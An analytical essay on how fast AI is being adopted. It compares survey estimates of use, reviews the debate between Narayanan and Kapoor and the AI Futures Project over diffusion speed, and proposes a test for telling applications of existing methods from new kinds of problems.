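Survey estimates of how many organisations use AI differ widely, mainly because the surveys count different things. Serious Insights' *State of AI 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) cites a figure of 88% from Stanford's AI Index. The consulting firm McKinsey reported the same figure in 2025, counting any organisation that regularly used AI in at least one part of its business. The US Census Bureau, which surveys firms of all sizes, including many tiny ones, found that about 18% used AI around the turn of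 the year.

| Group | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations, AI Index 2026 | Any adoption | 88% |
| The same, by business function | Deployment of agents | Under 10% in nearly all functions |
| US firms, around January 2026 | Any business function | About 18% |
| Researchers worldwide, 2024 | AI tools in their work | 37% |
| Researchers worldwide, 2025 | AI tools in their work | 58% |
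| US adults, August 2024 | Any generative AI | 40% |
| US working hours, August 2024 | Hours spent using generative AI | 0.5–3.5% |

The figures for researchers come from a survey cited in *Charting a Course for AI in Science*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The figures suggest that many people use AI, but not yet for much of their work. The last two rows show this best because they describe the same country in the same month. The study behind them estimated that AI raises labour productivity by between 0.125% and 0.875%, assuming people save a quarter of the hours in which they use it. The data are over two years old, and use has certainly grown since.

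Scientists are among the heaviest users of AI. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day. AI saved respondents an average of nearly seven hours a week, about 17% of a 40-hour week, and they put most of that time back into research.

That gain is large, but the scientists estimated it themselves. Hall (2026), in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, notes that the survey recruited through online panels, which may have attracted unusually keen users. Many of the people who wrote the study also work for Google, which sells AI. And of the scientists who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced.

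About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. A laboratory that produces ten hypotheses a month and can test ten has no backlog. If AI doubles the number of hypotheses but the laboratory can still test only ten, the backlog grows by ten a month. The laboratory completes no more experiments than before, but it may still gain if it can identify the best ten of the twenty and test those. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) treats checking AI-generated ideas as the biggest question that research agents raise for science funders.

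Automated laboratories might clear the backlog, but so far people can automate real experiments mostly in chemistry, according to James Zou, a Stanford data scientist who has built fully virtual laboratories. He told Hall that work with animals is much harder to automate. For now, the seven hours are probably a better measure of how much easier scientists' desk work has become than of how much faster science is moving.

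### Whether capable agents will shorten the lag

Narayanan and Kapoor's April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology", became the standard argument that AI will spread slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes its forecast that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades". Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, divide that spread into four stages: a method, such as the language model; a product built on it, such as a code editor; early adoption by individuals; and the adaptation of everything around the product. Each stage has its own pace, and developing methods faster does not necessarily speed up that final adaptation.

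Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is a list of about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems still rely on statistical methods that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason. They describe a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

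The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that these examples are out of date. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool in the 2010s needed meetings, a contract, engineers and training sessions, while a doctor today can get a second opinion by typing the case into a chatbot. The group cites surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year. It argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and the users who matter most are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces.

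General models do remove much of the work of collecting data and connecting systems, because they arrive already trained and agents can use the same screens and documents as an employee. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves acknowledge that language models have made it almost trivial to build a translation program. The survey figures are weaker evidence, because a doctor who has asked ChatGPT one question counts as much as one who consults it about every patient.

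The two sides also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that driverless cars took over two decades to develop, because developers had to make each round of testing safe before they could attempt a larger one. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so a system that learned as efficiently as a person would not need decades.

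More efficient learning would shorten the training of self-driving cars but do little to shorten the testing needed to show that they are safe. If people cause roughly one death per 100 million miles, a fleet has to drive about 300 million miles without causing one before its owner can be 95% confident that it is at least as safe. A thousand cars that each cover 50,000 miles a year would need six years. The owner could use simulations or counts of minor crashes as evidence instead, but a regulator would have to accept them.

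Much of the disagreement is about how capable AI will become. The AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that it expected AI to begin improving itself rapidly within two to ten years, and that such systems could then help remove the remaining obstacles, including bureaucratic ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, argues that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, and that this would be true even if AI improved itself.

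Up to 2026, neither forecast has held everywhere. Programmers, who can test a result in seconds and don't need anyone's permission, have adopted agents very quickly, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Agents are still rare in most other business functions. The lag will probably keep shrinking where data and integration cause it, and persist where someone must run a physical test, rebuild an organisation or accept legal responsibility.

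### Where application ends and a new kind of problem begins

Applying a method in a new field often takes invention too. David and Wright quote the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, who observed that technologies like the electric motor open up opportunities instead of providing finished solutions. In the motor's case, someone still had to invent the single-storey factory. If every such adaptation counted as a new kind of problem, progress would never appear to stop, but if none did, even AlphaFold 2 would be only an application of attention to biology.

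The test used earlier for the burst of 2012 to 2016 also separates applications from new kinds of problems. A project is an application if an existing training procedure would run on its data and produce the same kind of output, however long the data takes to collect. It tackles a new kind of problem if no earlier system did the job usefully and the project has to create a source of data, a training signal or a kind of output that did not exist.

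| Task | What is missing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding another disease in chest X-rays | More labelled pictures | Application |
| Deciding which mammograms need two readers | A trial and a new rota | Application |
| Settling insurance claims with an agent | Access, checks and permission | Application |
| Folding laundry in any home | Records of touch and force, and a score for the result | New kind |
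| Predicting which untested hypotheses are true | Results of failed experiments, which laboratories seldom publish | New kind |

A project can take a lot of effort and still only apply an existing method. The Swedish trial took years and changed how hospitals work, but its network did what image classifiers had done since 2012. A project should also be classified before its result is known, because afterwards people can call any success an application or a breakthrough, depending on how they already view deep learning. A team can do this by writing down, before it starts, what the project still lacks.

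Whether a task counts as a new kind of problem also depends on the date. In 2015, sorting legal contracts by type required a program trained on its own labelled examples, and drafting contracts from a client's instructions would have been a new kind of problem. Both are now applications of a general model. Solving a new kind of problem therefore adds to the tasks left for existing methods, sometimes by thousands, and these additions would stop during a plateau.

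Applying existing methods can also produce the data needed for new problems. Lee expected one of his waves of AI to fill shops, factories and homes with sensors that recorded things nobody had captured before. An insurer that records every case in which its staff overrule the network, and why, is creating data for training judgement, and that data did not exist when the project began.
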